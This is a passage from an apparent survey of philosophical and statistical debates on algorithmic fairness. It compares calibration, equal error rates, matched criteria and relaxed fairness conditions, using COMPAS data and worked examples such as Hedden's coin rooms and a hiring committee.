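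That answer is logically correct, but a defender of equal error rates can restate the condition so that it covers only groups that matter socially, which makes the rooms irrelevant. The defender would still have to explain why a difference in error rates that is harmless between rooms is unfair between races. The obvious explanation is that false accusations do more damage to a group that has already suffered injustice. Hedden would say that this is a reason to change the decisions made with the predictor, or society, rather than the predictor itself. He compared it to a congestion charge that falls hardest on poor drivers, where a city might keep the charge and cut their income tax. He also admitted that such remedies are often politically impossible, and that it can then be right to modify a predictor that is itself fair.

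### Predictions made from other people's data

The label reader gets each person's chance from that person's own coin. Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, object that predictions about people rarely work this way. We can learn a coin's bias by tossing it many times, but a court can't release the same defendant many times and count how often they reoffend. The developers of COMPAS used data on thousands of other defendants, which is like tossing many similar coins once each.

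They argue that this difference matters morally. Suppose a car insurer can set a driver's premium with a model trained on her own driving or with one trained on many people, some of them like her in age and gender. With the second model, she may be charged for accidents that other people caused. Many philosophers think people have a claim to be treated as individuals, and predicting from other people's data goes against that claim. Other considerations can override it. For example, an emergency doctor should use statistics about patients of the same race if that makes the patient more likely to survive. But a practice that overrides the claim needs a justification, and it may be justified only if its mistakes burden different groups proportionately, which might mean at equal error rates. Hedden's example would not rule this out, because nobody in it uses other people's data.

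The philosopher Frederick Schauer denies that there is a clear line between judging someone by her own record and judging her by a class she belongs to, since both rely on generalization. Viganò and colleagues reply that a generalization about one person over time still differs from one about a class of people.

Even if they are right about that, they claim only that Hedden has not ruled out equal error rates as a requirement, and they do not say which criterion fairness does require. A second example in Hedden's paper also seems to meet their objection. In it, people scored by any calibrated predictor of reoffending or loan default are sent to two rooms at random. The predictor's error rates may differ between the rooms, yet it treats no one unfairly because of their room. Such a predictor can be trained on other people's data, and perhaps it wrongs everyone by failing to treat them as individuals.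 But it does this in both rooms, so the wrong is no reason to equalize the error rates between them.

### Error rates under a single cutoff

The label reader treats the two rooms identically but makes twice as many mistakes in room B, because the cases there are harder to predict. Everyone in room B has a coin close to fair, while most coins in room A are clearly biased toward heads or tails.

Economists and statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. Marginal cases lie near the cutoff, and infra-marginal cases lie further away. Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel brought the problem into the debate on algorithms in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018). As Hedden describes their view, a fair predictor treats marginal cases alike, so the least suspicious Black person it flags should be exactly as suspicious as the least suspicious white one. But error rates also depend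 on the people far from the cutoff.

Let n(s) be the number of people in a group with score s. If the scores are calibrated, n(s) × (1 − s) of these people do not have the outcome. The false positive rate is the sum of n(s) × (1 − s) over the scores above the cutoff, divided by the same sum over all scores. In room A it is 12 × 0.25 / (12 × 0.25 + 8 × 0.875) = 3/10, and in room B it is 10 × 0.4 / (10 × 0.4 + 10 × 0.6) = 4/10. The cutoff is the same in both rooms, so the rates differ only because n(s) differs.

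Equalizing the error rates would not help anyone in room B. The labels already allow the best possible predictions, so the only way to equalize both error rates is to predict worse in room A. For example, the predictor could ignore the labels of two thirds of the people in room A, chosen at random, and predict heads for 45 percent of those. Both error rates in room A would then be 40 percent, as in room B, and room A would have twice as many wrong predictions as before.

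This defence of a single cutoff is weaker outside the example, because a person's risk score, unlike a coin's bias, depends on what someone has recorded. Suppose a bank has detailed records on one group of applicants and few on another. Its scores for the second group will cluster in the middle, and it will make more mistakes about them, even if the scores are calibrated and the cutoff is the same for everyone. Those applicants do have a complaint, and the remedy is to collect better information about them.

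Unequal error rates can therefore be a symptom of unfairness without being unfair in themselves. Deborah Hellman, a legal scholar, takes a similar position in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), where she looks at the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. The higher the ratio, the more a tool errs on the side of detaining people rather than releasing them. If the ratio differs between groups, the people who built the tool may be giving less weight to wrongful detention in one group than in the other. Hellman treats such a difference as potential evidence of unfairness but does not require the ratios to be equal.

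In Broward County the ratio was 1.6 for Black defendants (44.9 / 28.0) and 0.5 for white defendants (23.5 / 47.7). A perfectly calibrated tool can produce a gap at least as large. In the previous section's example, the calibrated tool's ratios were about 2.7 and 0.4, so the COMPAS ratios are weak evidence that anyone weighed the errors differently for the two groups. Hedden accepts that violating a criterion can be evidence of unfairness, and says the strength of that evidence depends on the base rates and on how many clear cases each group contains.

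### A hiring committee that is not calibrated

Hedden's example does not rule out calibration as a requirement of fairness, but he did not prove that it is one. He argues briefly that if a score of 0.7 means a higher probability of reoffending for one group than for another, relying on the score seems to treat people differently because of their group.

Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, tests this idea on a hiring decision. Five hundred men and 500 women apply for a job. Past discrimination has kept women from gaining experience, so 180 of the men are qualified but only 20 of the women. A committee correctly classifies 90 percent of qualified applicants and 90 percent of unqualified applicants, among both men and women.

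| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and approved | 162 | 18 |
| Unqualified and approved | 32 | 48 |
| Qualified and rejected | 18 | 2 |
| Unqualified and rejected | 288 | 432 |

Both error rates are 10 percent for men and for women. But the committee's verdict is far from calibrated between the groups, since 84 percent of the approved men are qualified (162 of 194), compared with 27 percent of the approved women (18 of 66).

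Researchers usually look for bias in hiring with audit studies, in which they send employers identical applications under male and female names and compare the responses. An audit study of this committee would find no bias, and Lippert-Rasmussen thinks most people would agree. He concludes that these three claims can't all be true:

- Lack of calibration is not unfair in hiring.
- Hiring and sentencing do not differ in this respect.
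- Lack of calibration is unfair in sentencing.

He rejects the third. To support the second, he argues that it can't matter whether a committee or a computer reaches the same verdicts. He adds that it doesn't help to say that punishment harms people while a job benefits them, since avoiding prison is also a benefit. To support the first, he imagines a committee that gives every man five extra points. The men it approves would still be more likely to be qualified than the women, so if calibration were a requirement of fairness, men could complain of bias against them under a rule that favours them.

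Lippert-Rasmussen also uses an argument for calibration against calibration. The philosopher Robert Long argued that a Black defendant has no complaint about his group's higher false positive rate, because he would have received the same COMPAS score if he had been white but otherwise the same. In the hiring case, an unqualified man who complains that approvals of women are more often mistaken is in the same position, because as a woman he would still have had a 10 percent chance of approval. If Long's argument works, it defeats both complaints.

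A case in Hedden's own paper supports the same conclusion. Suppose the coins have no labels, but we know that every coin in room A has a 0.1 chance of heads and every coin in room B a 0.3 chance. A calibrated predictor must then score people by their room, so it can't be blind to group membership. Hedden says he would rather give up blindness. But he defended calibration by arguing that it prevents us from treating people differently because of their group, and here it requires us to do so.

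Miscalibration is harmful in the hiring example. An employer who hires everyone the committee approves will find that nearly three quarters of the women hired can't do the job. The employer has reason to complain about the committee, and so do the qualified women whose colleagues come to doubt them. Whether this makes the committee unfair depends on whether fairness concerns only how the committee treats applicants or also what its verdicts lead people to believe about them.

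### Film recommendations and parole

Loi and Heitz (2022) argue in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* that the answer depends on how people use the score. They define unfairness as discrimination, following an earlier book by Lippert-Rasmussen. Roughly, someone discriminates if they treat a person worse because that person belongs to a socially important group, and acts of that kind either leave the group worse off or come from hostility or contempt.

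In their first example, Ann and Bob get film recommendations with a score that is supposed to be the probability of enjoying the film. A film they enjoy is worth 1, a film they dislike −1, and staying home 0. A film they have probability p of enjoying is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so they should watch it if p is above 0.5. If all probabilities are equally common, this rule yields an average of 0.25 per recommendation. Ann gets this average because women's scores are calibrated, but men's scores are not. If Bob's scores are 0.2 too high, he also watches films with true probabilities between 0.3 and 0.5, and his average falls to 0.21. Men end up worse off because of their gender, which is discrimination.

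Equal error rates would not protect him. Men and women could watch equally many films that they should have skipped, even if each of the men's films had a 10 percent chance of pleasing them and each of the women's had a 40 percent chance. The average loss per film would then be 0.8 for men and 0.2 for women.

Hellman held that predictive accuracy mainly concerns what to believe, and that error rates bear on how to act. The film example is a good reply, because Bob acts on his scores and suffers for it. He could complain that his scores are wrong, and also that they are worse than Ann's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* notes that the literature covers both comparative and non-comparative complaints, whether or not the non-comparative ones are really about fairness.

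In the second example, a judge decides on parole. The only harm counted is keeping someone in prison who would not have reoffended, and it has a value of 1. The expected harm to a non-reoffender is then the false positive rate. If the judge labels men and women "high risk" or "low risk" with equal error rates, non-reoffending men and women have the same expected harm. Because the base rates differ, the labels can't be calibrated, yet neither group is worse off. So Loi and Heitz conclude only that violating calibration isn't always unfair.

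The parole example is less clearly a case of fairness. To equalize the error rates, the judge may have to use different cutoffs for men and women, so that a man stays in prison while a woman with the same calibrated risk goes free. Many people would call that unfair. The result also depends on whose harm we average. Suppose 50 percent of men and 40 percent of women would reoffend, and the false positive rate is 30 percent for both. The average harm is then equal among non-reoffenders, but among all prisoners it is 0.15 for men and 0.18 for women. Loi and Heitz discuss averaging over all prisoners in a footnote. Equalizing that average would require unequal false positive rates, and it would still not require calibration.

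### How the evidence relates to the outcome

Hedden's label reader and Lippert-Rasmussen's committee both follow the principle of treating people alike when the evidence about them is the same, whatever their group. Yet the label reader is calibrated but has unequal error rates, while the committee has equal error rates but is not calibrated.

The difference comes from the direction of causation. A coin's bias produces the outcome. People with the same label therefore have the same chance of heads in either room, but those who got heads in room A had a different mix of coins from those who got heads in room B. In the hiring example, being qualified produces the evidence the committee sees. Qualified men and qualified women make the same impression, but applicants who seem qualified are more likely to be qualified if they come from the group with more qualified members.

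Jacy Reese Anthis and Victor Veitch made a general argument of this kind in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (2023). They start from counterfactual fairness, the requirement that a person would have received the same prediction if they had belonged to a different group. Nobody can observe what would have happened, but in three situations they show that the requirement is equivalent to a statistical criterion that one can check:

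- If group membership distorts the measurements, the equivalent criterion is that the predictor flags the same share of each group.
- If people enter the data depending on their group and their outcome, it is equal error rates.
- If people enter the data depending on their group and their other characteristics, it is calibration.

The clerk from the previous section helps explain the last two. Suppose a predictor is calibrated and has equal error rates in the whole population, and the clerk then enters every reoffender from one group twice. The error rates stay the same, but calibration fails. Suppose the clerk instead duplicates the entries of everyone in that group with a long criminal record. People with the same record still reoffend at the same rate, so a score that depends only on the record stays calibrated, but that group's error rates change. In each case the predictor is as fair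 as it was before, but it now meets only one of the two criteria.

This would make much of the conflict a question about how the data were produced, but several answers can be true at once. In Broward County, police may have arrested offenders from one group more often than from another, and the sample contains only people whom police had already arrested. In that case, no single criterion is obviously right. *Yet another impossibility theorem in algorithmic fairness* (2023) identifies realistic circumstances in which any counterfactually fair predictor violates both equal error rates and equal predictive value. This is consistent with Anthis and Veitch's result, which concerns particular situations.

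Counterfactual fairness is ambiguous because it depends on what else we change when we imagine that a Black defendant had been white. If we change only his race, his COMPAS score stays the same. If we also suppose that he would have had a different school, a different job and fewer encounters with the police, his score might have been lower. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks the first comparison is the right one for judging a procedure and that the second may matter for social justice.

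### Beigang's matched criteria

Beigang (2023), in *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, keeps both equal error rates and equal predictive value but changes which people they compare. On his account, a gap between two groups is unfair if group membership causes it. To find out whether it does, he uses matching, a statistical technique for estimating causal effects without an experiment. He pairs each person in one group with a person in the other who is similar in the relevant respects, and applies the two criteria only to the pairs. In his doctoral thesis, *Causal models and algorithmic fairness*, he argues that this resolves the impossibility.

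For example, suppose the calibrated tool from the previous section, whose false positive rates were 53 and 22 percent, flags exactly the people who have a prior arrest. That is 667 of the 1,000 people in the first group and 333 of the 1,000 in the second. In both groups, 60 percent of the people with a prior arrest and 30 percent of the others reoffend. Matching people across the groups on prior arrests gives 333 pairs with one and 333 pairs without. Among the matched people in each group, 200 of the 333 flagged and 100 of the 333 unflagged reoffend. The false positive rate is now 36 percent, the false negative rate 33 percent and the predictive value 60 percent in both matched groups.

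The conflict disappears because matching makes the base rates equal, which is one of the theorem's two exceptions. By Chouldechova's identity, matched groups with equal error rates must also have equal predictive values. But matched groups with equal predictive values can have different error rates, so the two criteria are compatible but not equivalent. For example, with a base rate of 50 percent, a predictive value of 60 percent is compatible with false positive and false negative rates of 40 percent each, and also with a false positive rate of 20 percent and a false negative rate of 70 percent.

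Honenberger, Ola and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility*, tested this idea on the COMPAS data. They drew 1,000 pairs, each made up of one Black and one white defendant with the same sex, age, number of prior convictions and charge. The gap in false positive rates fell from 22 to 8 percentage points, the gap in false negative rates from 20 to 6, and the gap in predictive value from 5 to 3. But Black defendants still had the higher false positive rate in every matched and unmatched dataset they built.

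They took this as stronger evidence that COMPAS is unfair by the standard of equal error rates. That seems premature, since they matched on only four characteristics, and the remaining gap may come from defendants' other answers. Matching also changed the sample. Defendants with no priors made up 51 percent of the pairs but 29 percent of the original data, and some records appeared up to seven times. In Hedden's example, matching on the labels is impossible, because no coin in room A has the same label as a coin in room B.

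The modified criteria also lose much of what made the originals attractive. People cared about equal error rates because innocent members of one group should not face more false accusations than innocent members of another. In the worked example, 53 percent of innocent people in one group are falsely accused, against 22 percent in the other, yet the matched criterion is satisfied. Equal predictive value was attractive because a judge could trust a flag equally for everyone. But judges see actual defendants, who are not matched, so "high risk" can still be right more often for one group if its flagged members have longer records.

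The matched criteria still preserve the principle that similar people should be treated alike, but their results depend on which similarities count. Matching on age and sex would leave most of the COMPAS gap, while matching on prior arrests would remove much of it. If police arrest Black residents more often than white residents for the same conduct, a Black defendant with two prior arrests may have done less than a white defendant with the same number. Under the matched criteria, giving them the same score would still be fair.

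## How far the fairness conflict survives changed conditions and circumstances

Someone who still wants both calibration and equal error rates after these counterexamples can try to relax only part of one condition. How much they must give up depends on which part they relax, how exactly the conditions must hold, and why the base rates differ.

### Calibration with one equal error rate

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, kept calibration and asked how much of equal error rates could survive beside it. Calibration ties the two kinds of error together. Suppose n people have a calibrated score of s. Of these, ns reoffend, and each of them scored 1 − s too low. The other n(1 − s) do not reoffend, and each of them scored s too high. Both errors add up to ns(1 − s). This holds at every score, so in any group the total overestimate for non-reoffenders equals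 the total underestimate for reoffenders. If non-reoffenders average x, reoffenders average y and the base rate is p, then

(1 − p)x = p(1 − y)

If a risk score is calibrated, the average score of non-reoffenders (x) and the average score of reoffenders (y) satisfy x = 1 − y in a group with a base rate of 50 percent, and 1.5x = 1 − y in a group with a base rate of 40 percent. So if non-reoffenders average 0.3 in both groups, reoffenders must average 0.7 in the first group and 0.55 in the second. A calibrated score can equalize either average across the groups, but it can equalize both only if x is 0, which means perfect prediction.

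Equalizing one average can make the predictions for one group less accurate. Suppose the best available scores average 0.3 for non-reoffenders and 0.7 for reoffenders in the group where 50 percent reoffend, and 0.2 and 0.7 in the group where 40 percent do. A court wants non-reoffenders to have the same average score in both groups. It can't lower the 0.3 without better data, so it has to raise the 0.2. Under the method of Pleiss and colleagues, it picks half of the 40 percent group at random and replaces each of their scores with 0.4. The scores are still calibrated, because 40 percent of a random half of the group reoffends. The group's non-reoffenders now average 0.3, halfway between 0.2 and 0.4, but the average for its reoffenders falls from 0.7 to 0.55.

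Nobody in the first group gains anything from this. The second group gets worse predictions, and chance decides who in it bears the loss. Pleiss and colleagues raise both objections. They also prove that no other calibrated method reaches the same equality with fewer errors, so another such method could distribute the errors differently but not reduce them.

Sometimes calibrated scores cannot equalize even one error measure across groups. The least informative calibrated score gives everyone their group's base rate, so the average score of white non-reoffenders in Broward County cannot exceed 0.39. If we score Black defendants by the reoffending rates in ProPublica's table, 35 percent for low risk and 63 percent for higher risk, non-reoffenders among them average about 0.48, which no calibrated score for white defendants can match. Pleiss and colleagues also found that they could not equalize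 this average for COMPAS, and they recommended collecting better data on the group with the larger errors.

They had more success with two other datasets. On census data, they predicted who earned more than $50,000 and equalized the scores of high-earning men and women, but the gap between low-earning men and women grew. On heart disease data, they weighted a missed case three times as heavily as a false alarm and equalized the weighted total between middle-aged and older adults. This took almost no adjustment because the totals were already nearly equal.

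### Weaker versions of calibration

One can also keep equal error rates and weaken calibration. Philosophers have proposed three weaker conditions. Each follows from calibration, and none follows from the others.

| Condition | What it requires | Compatible with equal error rates when base rates differ? |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive Equity | People with the same score reoffend at the same rate in every group, whatever that rate is | For labels, only if the tool is always right or always wrong |
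| Base Rate Tracking | Each group's average score exceeds its base rate by the same amount | Only with perfect prediction |
| Spanning | Each group's base rate lies between its lowest and highest scores | Yes |

Benjamin Eva proposed Base Rate Tracking in 2022. It allows a score to overstate everyone's risk, as long as the overstatement is the same amount d for every group. This weaker condition does not remove the conflict. In the proof of the theorem, a group's average score x + (y − x)p had to equal p, and now it has to equal p + d. The two lines must still have the same slope, so y − x = 1, and the prediction is again perfect.

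Predictive Equity fails for labels when two groups have equal error rates but different base odds of reoffending, except in two extreme cases. Among flagged people, the odds of reoffending equal the group's base odds multiplied by a ratio: the share of reoffenders the tool flags, divided by the share of non-reoffenders it flags. Equal error rates make this ratio the same in both groups. Since the base odds differ, the products can match only if both are zero or both are infinite, which means that either no flagged person reoffends or all of them do. The same reasoning applies to unflagged people, so the tool must be either perfect or wrong about everyone, in which case swapping the labels makes it perfect.

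Weakening calibration to spanning avoids the conflict, because spanning requires only that each group's base rate lie within the range of its scores. For example, one of three people in the first group reoffends, and two of three in the second. Every reoffender has a score of 2/3 and everyone else 1/3. The base rates, 1/3 and 2/3, lie within the range of scores, and people with the same outcome have the same average score in both groups. The scores aren't calibrated, because everyone with a score of 2/3 reoffends, rather than two-thirds of them.

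This example is less impressive than it looks because its score separates reoffenders from non-reoffenders perfectly. Replacing 1/3 and 2/3 with 0 and 1 would give a perfect predictor. Imperfect tools can satisfy Spanning too, because it is a weak condition. If we treat "not flagged" and "flagged" as scores of 0 and 1, any tool that flags some but not all members of each group satisfies it, including COMPAS.

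Spanning keeps only calibration's ban on one gross error, scoring everyone in a group above the group's base rate or everyone below it. Suppose 40 percent of a group of 1,000 reoffend. A tool that gives 999 of them a score of 0.9 satisfies Spanning if the last person's score is 0.3. Its defenders propose it only as a necessary condition, to be combined with equal error rates, and they point out that nobody can guarantee both by giving extreme scores without knowing who will reoffend. They add that Spanning, like calibration, would require every score to be exactly right if it held for every possible group, because a group of one person has a base rate of 0 or 1. Predictive Equity has no such ideal, since any scheme that gives each person a different score satisfies it for every group, even a scheme that scores all Black defendants above all white ones.

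People wanted calibration so that a judge could take a score of 0.6 to mean a 60 percent risk, whoever the defendant was, but spanning gives that up.

### One condition for the score, another for the decision

The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues places all its conditions on the score, and Chouldechova's identity concerns only labels. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2021) instead requires the score to be calibrated and requires equal error rates only of the decisions made by applying one cutoff to that score.

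The tool described earlier flags 60 percent of reoffenders and about 27 percent of non-reoffenders in both groups. Among the people it flags, 69 percent reoffend in the group with a 50 percent reoffending rate and 60 percent in the group with a 40 percent rate. Among those it does not flag, 35 and 27 percent reoffend. If the tool reports these four rates as scores, the scores are calibrated by construction. A judge who detains everyone with a score above 0.5, whatever their group, detains exactly the people the tool flagged, so her decisions have equal error rates in both groups.

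The theorem still holds, because non-reoffenders' scores average 0.44 in one group and 0.36 in the other, which violates the condition that Kleinberg and colleagues imposed on averages. The judge's decisions do not violate it, because a decision depends only on which side of the cutoff a score falls. Anyone concerned about wrongful detention has reason to care more about the decisions than the averages.

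Reich and Vijaykumar proved that a calibrated risk score can be combined with equal error rates across groups exactly when, in every group, the people above the cutoff reoffend at a rate at least as high as the cutoff and the people below it reoffend at a lower rate. This condition is hardest to meet for flagged members of the low-risk group and unflagged members of the high-risk group. If the base rates were 70 and 10 percent and the cutoff 0.5, a tool would have to flag reoffenders at no less than nine times the rate of non-reoffenders. Better data therefore makes the combination easier to achieve.

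Using a cutoff of 0.54 on COMPAS, Reich and Vijaykumar found calibrated scores that removed the racial gap in error rates. Pleiss and colleagues had failed on the same tool, but they were trying to equalize averages. Reich and Vijaykumar also used a US household survey with more than 1,800 variables to predict, as a lender might, whether people could pay their rent and bills two years later. With the most accurate score, the lender would approve 79.5 percent of creditworthy applicants with more education and 66.1 percent of those with less. Their method approved 72.7 percent in both groups and raised the lender's loss from 0.517 to 0.532 on their scale. Deleting the sensitive variables, which is common practice, lowered the approval rates to 60.3 and 51.8 percent and raised the loss to 0.591.

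The method has three drawbacks. It changes some people's scores at random, as the method of Pleiss and colleagues does. It also relies on withholding information from the decision-maker, since a judge who saw the original scores would detain different people. Finally, it depends on the cutoff. If another judge in the example detained only people with scores above 0.65, she would detain everyone the tool flagged in the first group and nobody in the second. Reich and Vijaykumar can extend the method to a range of cutoffs, but fewer tools then meet its conditions.

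Reich and Vijaykumar acknowledge that the conflict also survives in a milder form. A detained person still has a 69 percent risk in one group and a 60 percent risk in the other. A judge who sees the scores knows this, but a parole board that later sees only the word "detained" does not.

### Older and broader theorems

Researchers on educational and employment testing ran into the same problem long before COMPAS. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) traces the debate to the 1960s and 1970s, when several writers proposed definitions of a fair test and showed that they could not all hold at once. In 1971 Robert Thorndike proposed that a test should select people from each group in proportion to the number who would succeed. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed that people who would succeed should have the same chance of selection in every group.

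If we read "reoffends" as "would succeed" and "flags" as "admits", the tool from the last example meets Cole's condition, because it admits 60 percent of future successes in both groups. It fails Thorndike's condition, because it admits about 87 people for every 100 who would succeed in one group, and 100 for every 100 in the other. Psychologists met this conflict half a century earlier, which is some evidence that it doesn't come from a quirk of machine learning. It is weaker evidence than the agreement among the 1930s definitions of computation, because the testing researchers worked in much the same framework, also comparing groups by shares of successes and failures.

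Smola and Smola tried to go beyond particular combinations of fairness criteria. They treat a criterion as a requirement that some function of a person's data, such as "1 if the score is above 0.5, otherwise 0", have the same average in both groups. Their theorem holds that if the groups' data differ at all, then whatever finite list of criteria is satisfied, some other criterion fails. For example, suppose everyone in one group scores 0.5, while half of the other group score 0.4 and half 0.6. The average scores match, but the share of people above 0.55 is zero in one group and a half in the other.

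The proof uses a kernel embedding, a machine learning technique that represents each group's distribution as a vector in an infinite-dimensional space, with different vectors for different distributions. Let δ be the difference between the two groups' vectors. Each criterion is a direction in that space and holds when that direction is perpendicular to δ. If δ is nonzero and perpendicular to every direction on the list, then δ is itself a direction not on the list, and the groups differ along it.

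The mathematics is sound, but the theorem matters for fairness only if every difference between the groups' data is unfair. In Hedden's example, the labels on the coins differ between the rooms, so every predictor fails some criterion, but a predictor that reads the labels still seems fair. Someone who thinks fairness requires three particular conditions needs only those three to hold. Smola and Smola accept that a limited class of criteria can have a complete finite list, and advise choosing criteria for the people a model affects.

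The more useful part of their paper derives the older results from this one. To rule out every difference in the scores, they replace the finite list with a check at every possible threshold. This yields three demands:

- The scores have the same distribution in both groups.
- They have the same distribution among people with the same outcome.
- A given score means the same reoffending rate in both groups.

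When base rates differ, any two of these three criteria conflict. The first two can both hold only if the score carries no information about who will reoffend. For example, a tool that flags 60 percent of reoffenders and 27 percent of non-reoffenders in both groups will flag a larger share of the group with more reoffenders, 43 percent against 40. Those shares can match only if the tool flags reoffenders and non-reoffenders at the same rate. The last two criteria can both hold only if the score separates reoffenders from non-reoffenders perfectly, and this result also applies to Predictive Equity for graded scores. No score can meet the first and third, because if both groups had the same scores and each score meant the same thing in both, their base rates would be equal.

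They also give a version for finite lists of criteria. If a calibrated score meets the m most informative criteria of the second demand, its average error is at most 1/(√(m + 1) × the difference in base rates). For base rates ten points apart, this bound is 1 when m is 99, which rules nothing out because no error can exceed 1, and it falls to 0.1 only when m reaches 9,999. In their test on COMPAS, the difference left after only two criteria was too small to measure.

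A conflict can also arise without rival fairness criteria. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than 2026) requires only that two groups bear the same average cost, whatever kind of cost a decision imposes. If even the best possible rule makes mistakes about one group, equality requires at least as high an error rate in the other. In Hedden's rooms, the best predictions are wrong for 20 percent of people in room A and 40 percent in room B, so equalizing the error rates would require at least 40 percent in both. This conflict arises even though the rooms have equal base rates, and it doesn't involve calibration.

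Than also argues that learning from limited data creates disparities even when a perfect rule exists. In the supporting theorem, the expected ratio between the groups' costs is at least 1/4 in the worst case. Equal costs give a ratio of 1, so this bound doesn't rule out equality. The argument's simpler point, that small groups supply fewer examples to learn from, is more persuasive.

### How close a tool can come

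Most of these theorems concern exact equality, which nobody expects from a real tool. The proof about averages shows how much slack the conditions need. If scores average x for non-reoffenders and y for reoffenders in both groups, the groups' overall averages differ by (y − x) times the difference in base rates. Calibration requires them to differ by the whole difference. The shortfall is therefore

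(difference in base rates) × (1 − (y − x))

When the base rates are 50 and 40 percent and the average scores are 0.3 for non-reoffenders and 0.7 for reoffenders, the scores overstate one group's risk by 0.06, as in the earlier example. A better tool, with averages of 0.1 and 0.9, would overstate it by only 0.02. So the conflict shrinks as the base rates approach each other and as prediction improves. The error never exceeds the difference in base rates unless the tool gives reoffenders lower scores on average than non-reoffenders.

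Labels behave similarly. Suppose the base rates are 50 and 40 percent and the tool misses 40 percent of reoffenders in both groups. Chouldechova's identity then gives these false positive rates:

| Positive predictive value | False positive rate, 50% group | False positive rate, 40% group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% in both | 40% | 27% | 13 points |
| 75% in both | 20% | 13% | 7 points |
| 90% in both | 7% | 4% | 2 points |
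| 75% and 70% | 20% | 17% | 3 points |

In the last row, the tool correctly flags 300 reoffenders in the first group of 1,000 and wrongly flags 100 of the 500 non-reoffenders. In the second group, it correctly flags 240 reoffenders and wrongly flags about 103 of the 600 non-reoffenders. If differences of up to five percentage points count as equal, the tool has equal error rates and equal predictive values, even though the exact theorem still applies to it.

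In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022) counted the combinations of error rates and predictive values, in whole percentage points, that keep two groups within a chosen margin of each other. Across all pairs of base rates, the count rose from 3,640 with no margin to 199,314 with a margin of ten points. With a margin of five points, there were many solutions when the base rates were less than 20 points apart, and more when both were near 50 percent.

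They also give a formula for conditions that use accuracy in place of predictive value. If the margin is γ and the base rates differ by d, the share of all possible pairs of error rates that qualify is 4γ/d − 4γ²/d², as long as d is at least 2γ. For a five-point margin and a 20-point difference, the share is 75 percent. This result is less relevant than it looks because exact equality was always possible under these conditions. Two groups with the same error rates also have the same accuracy whenever the false positive rate equals the false negative rate.

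Their experiments used five real datasets: school examinations in Ukraine, student grades in Portugal, loans in Taiwan, diabetes in Bangladesh and US census data. They looked for a list of people, 30 percent of them selected in error, that kept all three measures within a small margin across groups. Such a list existed for 29 of 32 combinations of a prediction task and a characteristic such as sex or race. For a census task about travel time, where base rates differed by up to 21 points between races, lists covering 5 to 55 percent of the population worked. For a German examination, with base rates of 27 percent in rural areas and 9 percent in cities, no list worked.

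The computer picked these lists using the true outcomes, so they show only that a suitable selection exists. A model has to find that selection from information available about people before their outcomes are known, a problem Bell and colleagues leave open.

If a tool used the whole five-point margin on each measure at Broward County's actual base rates, its flags might be right 65 percent of the time for Black defendants and 60 percent for white defendants. By Chouldechova's identity, it would still have to miss at least 48 percent of Black reoffenders, compared with the 28 percent that COMPAS missed.

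It also matters whether one measures a gap as a difference or a ratio. In the first three rows of the table, the difference shrinks from 13 percentage points to 2, but an innocent member of the first group is 1.5 times as likely to be flagged in every row, because greater accuracy doesn't reduce the ratio. Than prefers ratios because a small absolute gap can hide a disproportionate burden when errors are rare, while Bell and colleagues use percentage points. Two points is a small difference to an individual deciding how much to fear a false accusation, but the ratio seems the better guide for a community that wonders why its members make up most of the falsely accused.

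### Where unequal base rates come from

The theorem does not apply if base rates are equal, so it matters a good deal whether a recorded difference between groups is real. Sorelle Friedler, Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian distinguished two worldviews in 2016. In the first, "what you see is what you get", the records describe people accurately. In the second, "we're all equal", the groups do not differ in what matters, so any difference in the records comes from how the records were made.

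Suppose the second view is true, and 400 of 1,000 people in each group commit a crime. A tool flags 240 of the 400 and 60 of the other 600 in both groups, so it is equally accurate for both by every measure. Police arrest 75 percent of the offenders in one group and 50 percent in the other, whether or not the tool flagged them. Someone who checks the tool against arrests will find this:

| | Heavily policed group | Lightly policed group |
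|---|---|---|
| Arrested | 300 | 200 |
| Flagged and arrested | 180 | 120 |
| Flagged, not arrested | 120 | 180 |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 17% | 22.5% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% |

On both measures that differ, the tool now looks biased against the lightly policed group. A developer who recalibrated it to arrests would lower that group's scores, favouring the people police watch less. In this case, the conflict between the conditions exists only in the arrest records, and recalibrating the tool to remove it would introduce a real injustice.

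Arrest records look the same whether police caught offenders in each group at different rates or the groups offended at different rates, so each worldview is an assumption people bring to the data. Other evidence, such as surveys of crime victims, can support one or the other, and the truth may well lie between them. The fairness conflict is real to the extent that the groups' offending rates really differ.

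Real differences in base rates can still change. Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, argues that the dilemma comes from looking only at the moment of decision. He calls this "formal" fairness and compares it to judging college applicants by grades and test scores alone, which treats equal records equally but repeats the inequalities of the schools behind them. His "substantive" alternative is to reduce both the social disparities that produce different base rates and the harm that a bad prediction does. He adds that US antidiscrimination law would generally bar algorithms that give up calibration in favour of other measures, which is a legal reason to look beyond the formula.

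Making the groups' base rates equal removes the contradiction, because equal base rates are one of the theorem's exceptions, and bringing them closer together reduces the conflict. With a predictive value of 60 percent and a false negative rate of 40 percent, lowering the higher base rate from 50 to 45 percent shrinks the gap in false positive rates from 13 points to 6. Changing what the label leads to doesn't remove the contradiction, but it can make it less harmful. If a court added a month instead of a year to every higher-risk defendant's sentence, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about six days more, on average, than their white counterparts, rather than two and a half months. If the label brought help with housing or drug treatment, being flagged by mistake might not be a harm.

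*What's Impossible about Algorithmic Fairness?* (Sahlgren, 2024) puts the first idea in terms of feasibility, meaning what people are able to bring about. Sahlgren argues, with what he calls cautious optimism, that fairness is feasible over time even if no imperfect tool can achieve it today, because people can act together to remove the inequalities that feed into such decisions.

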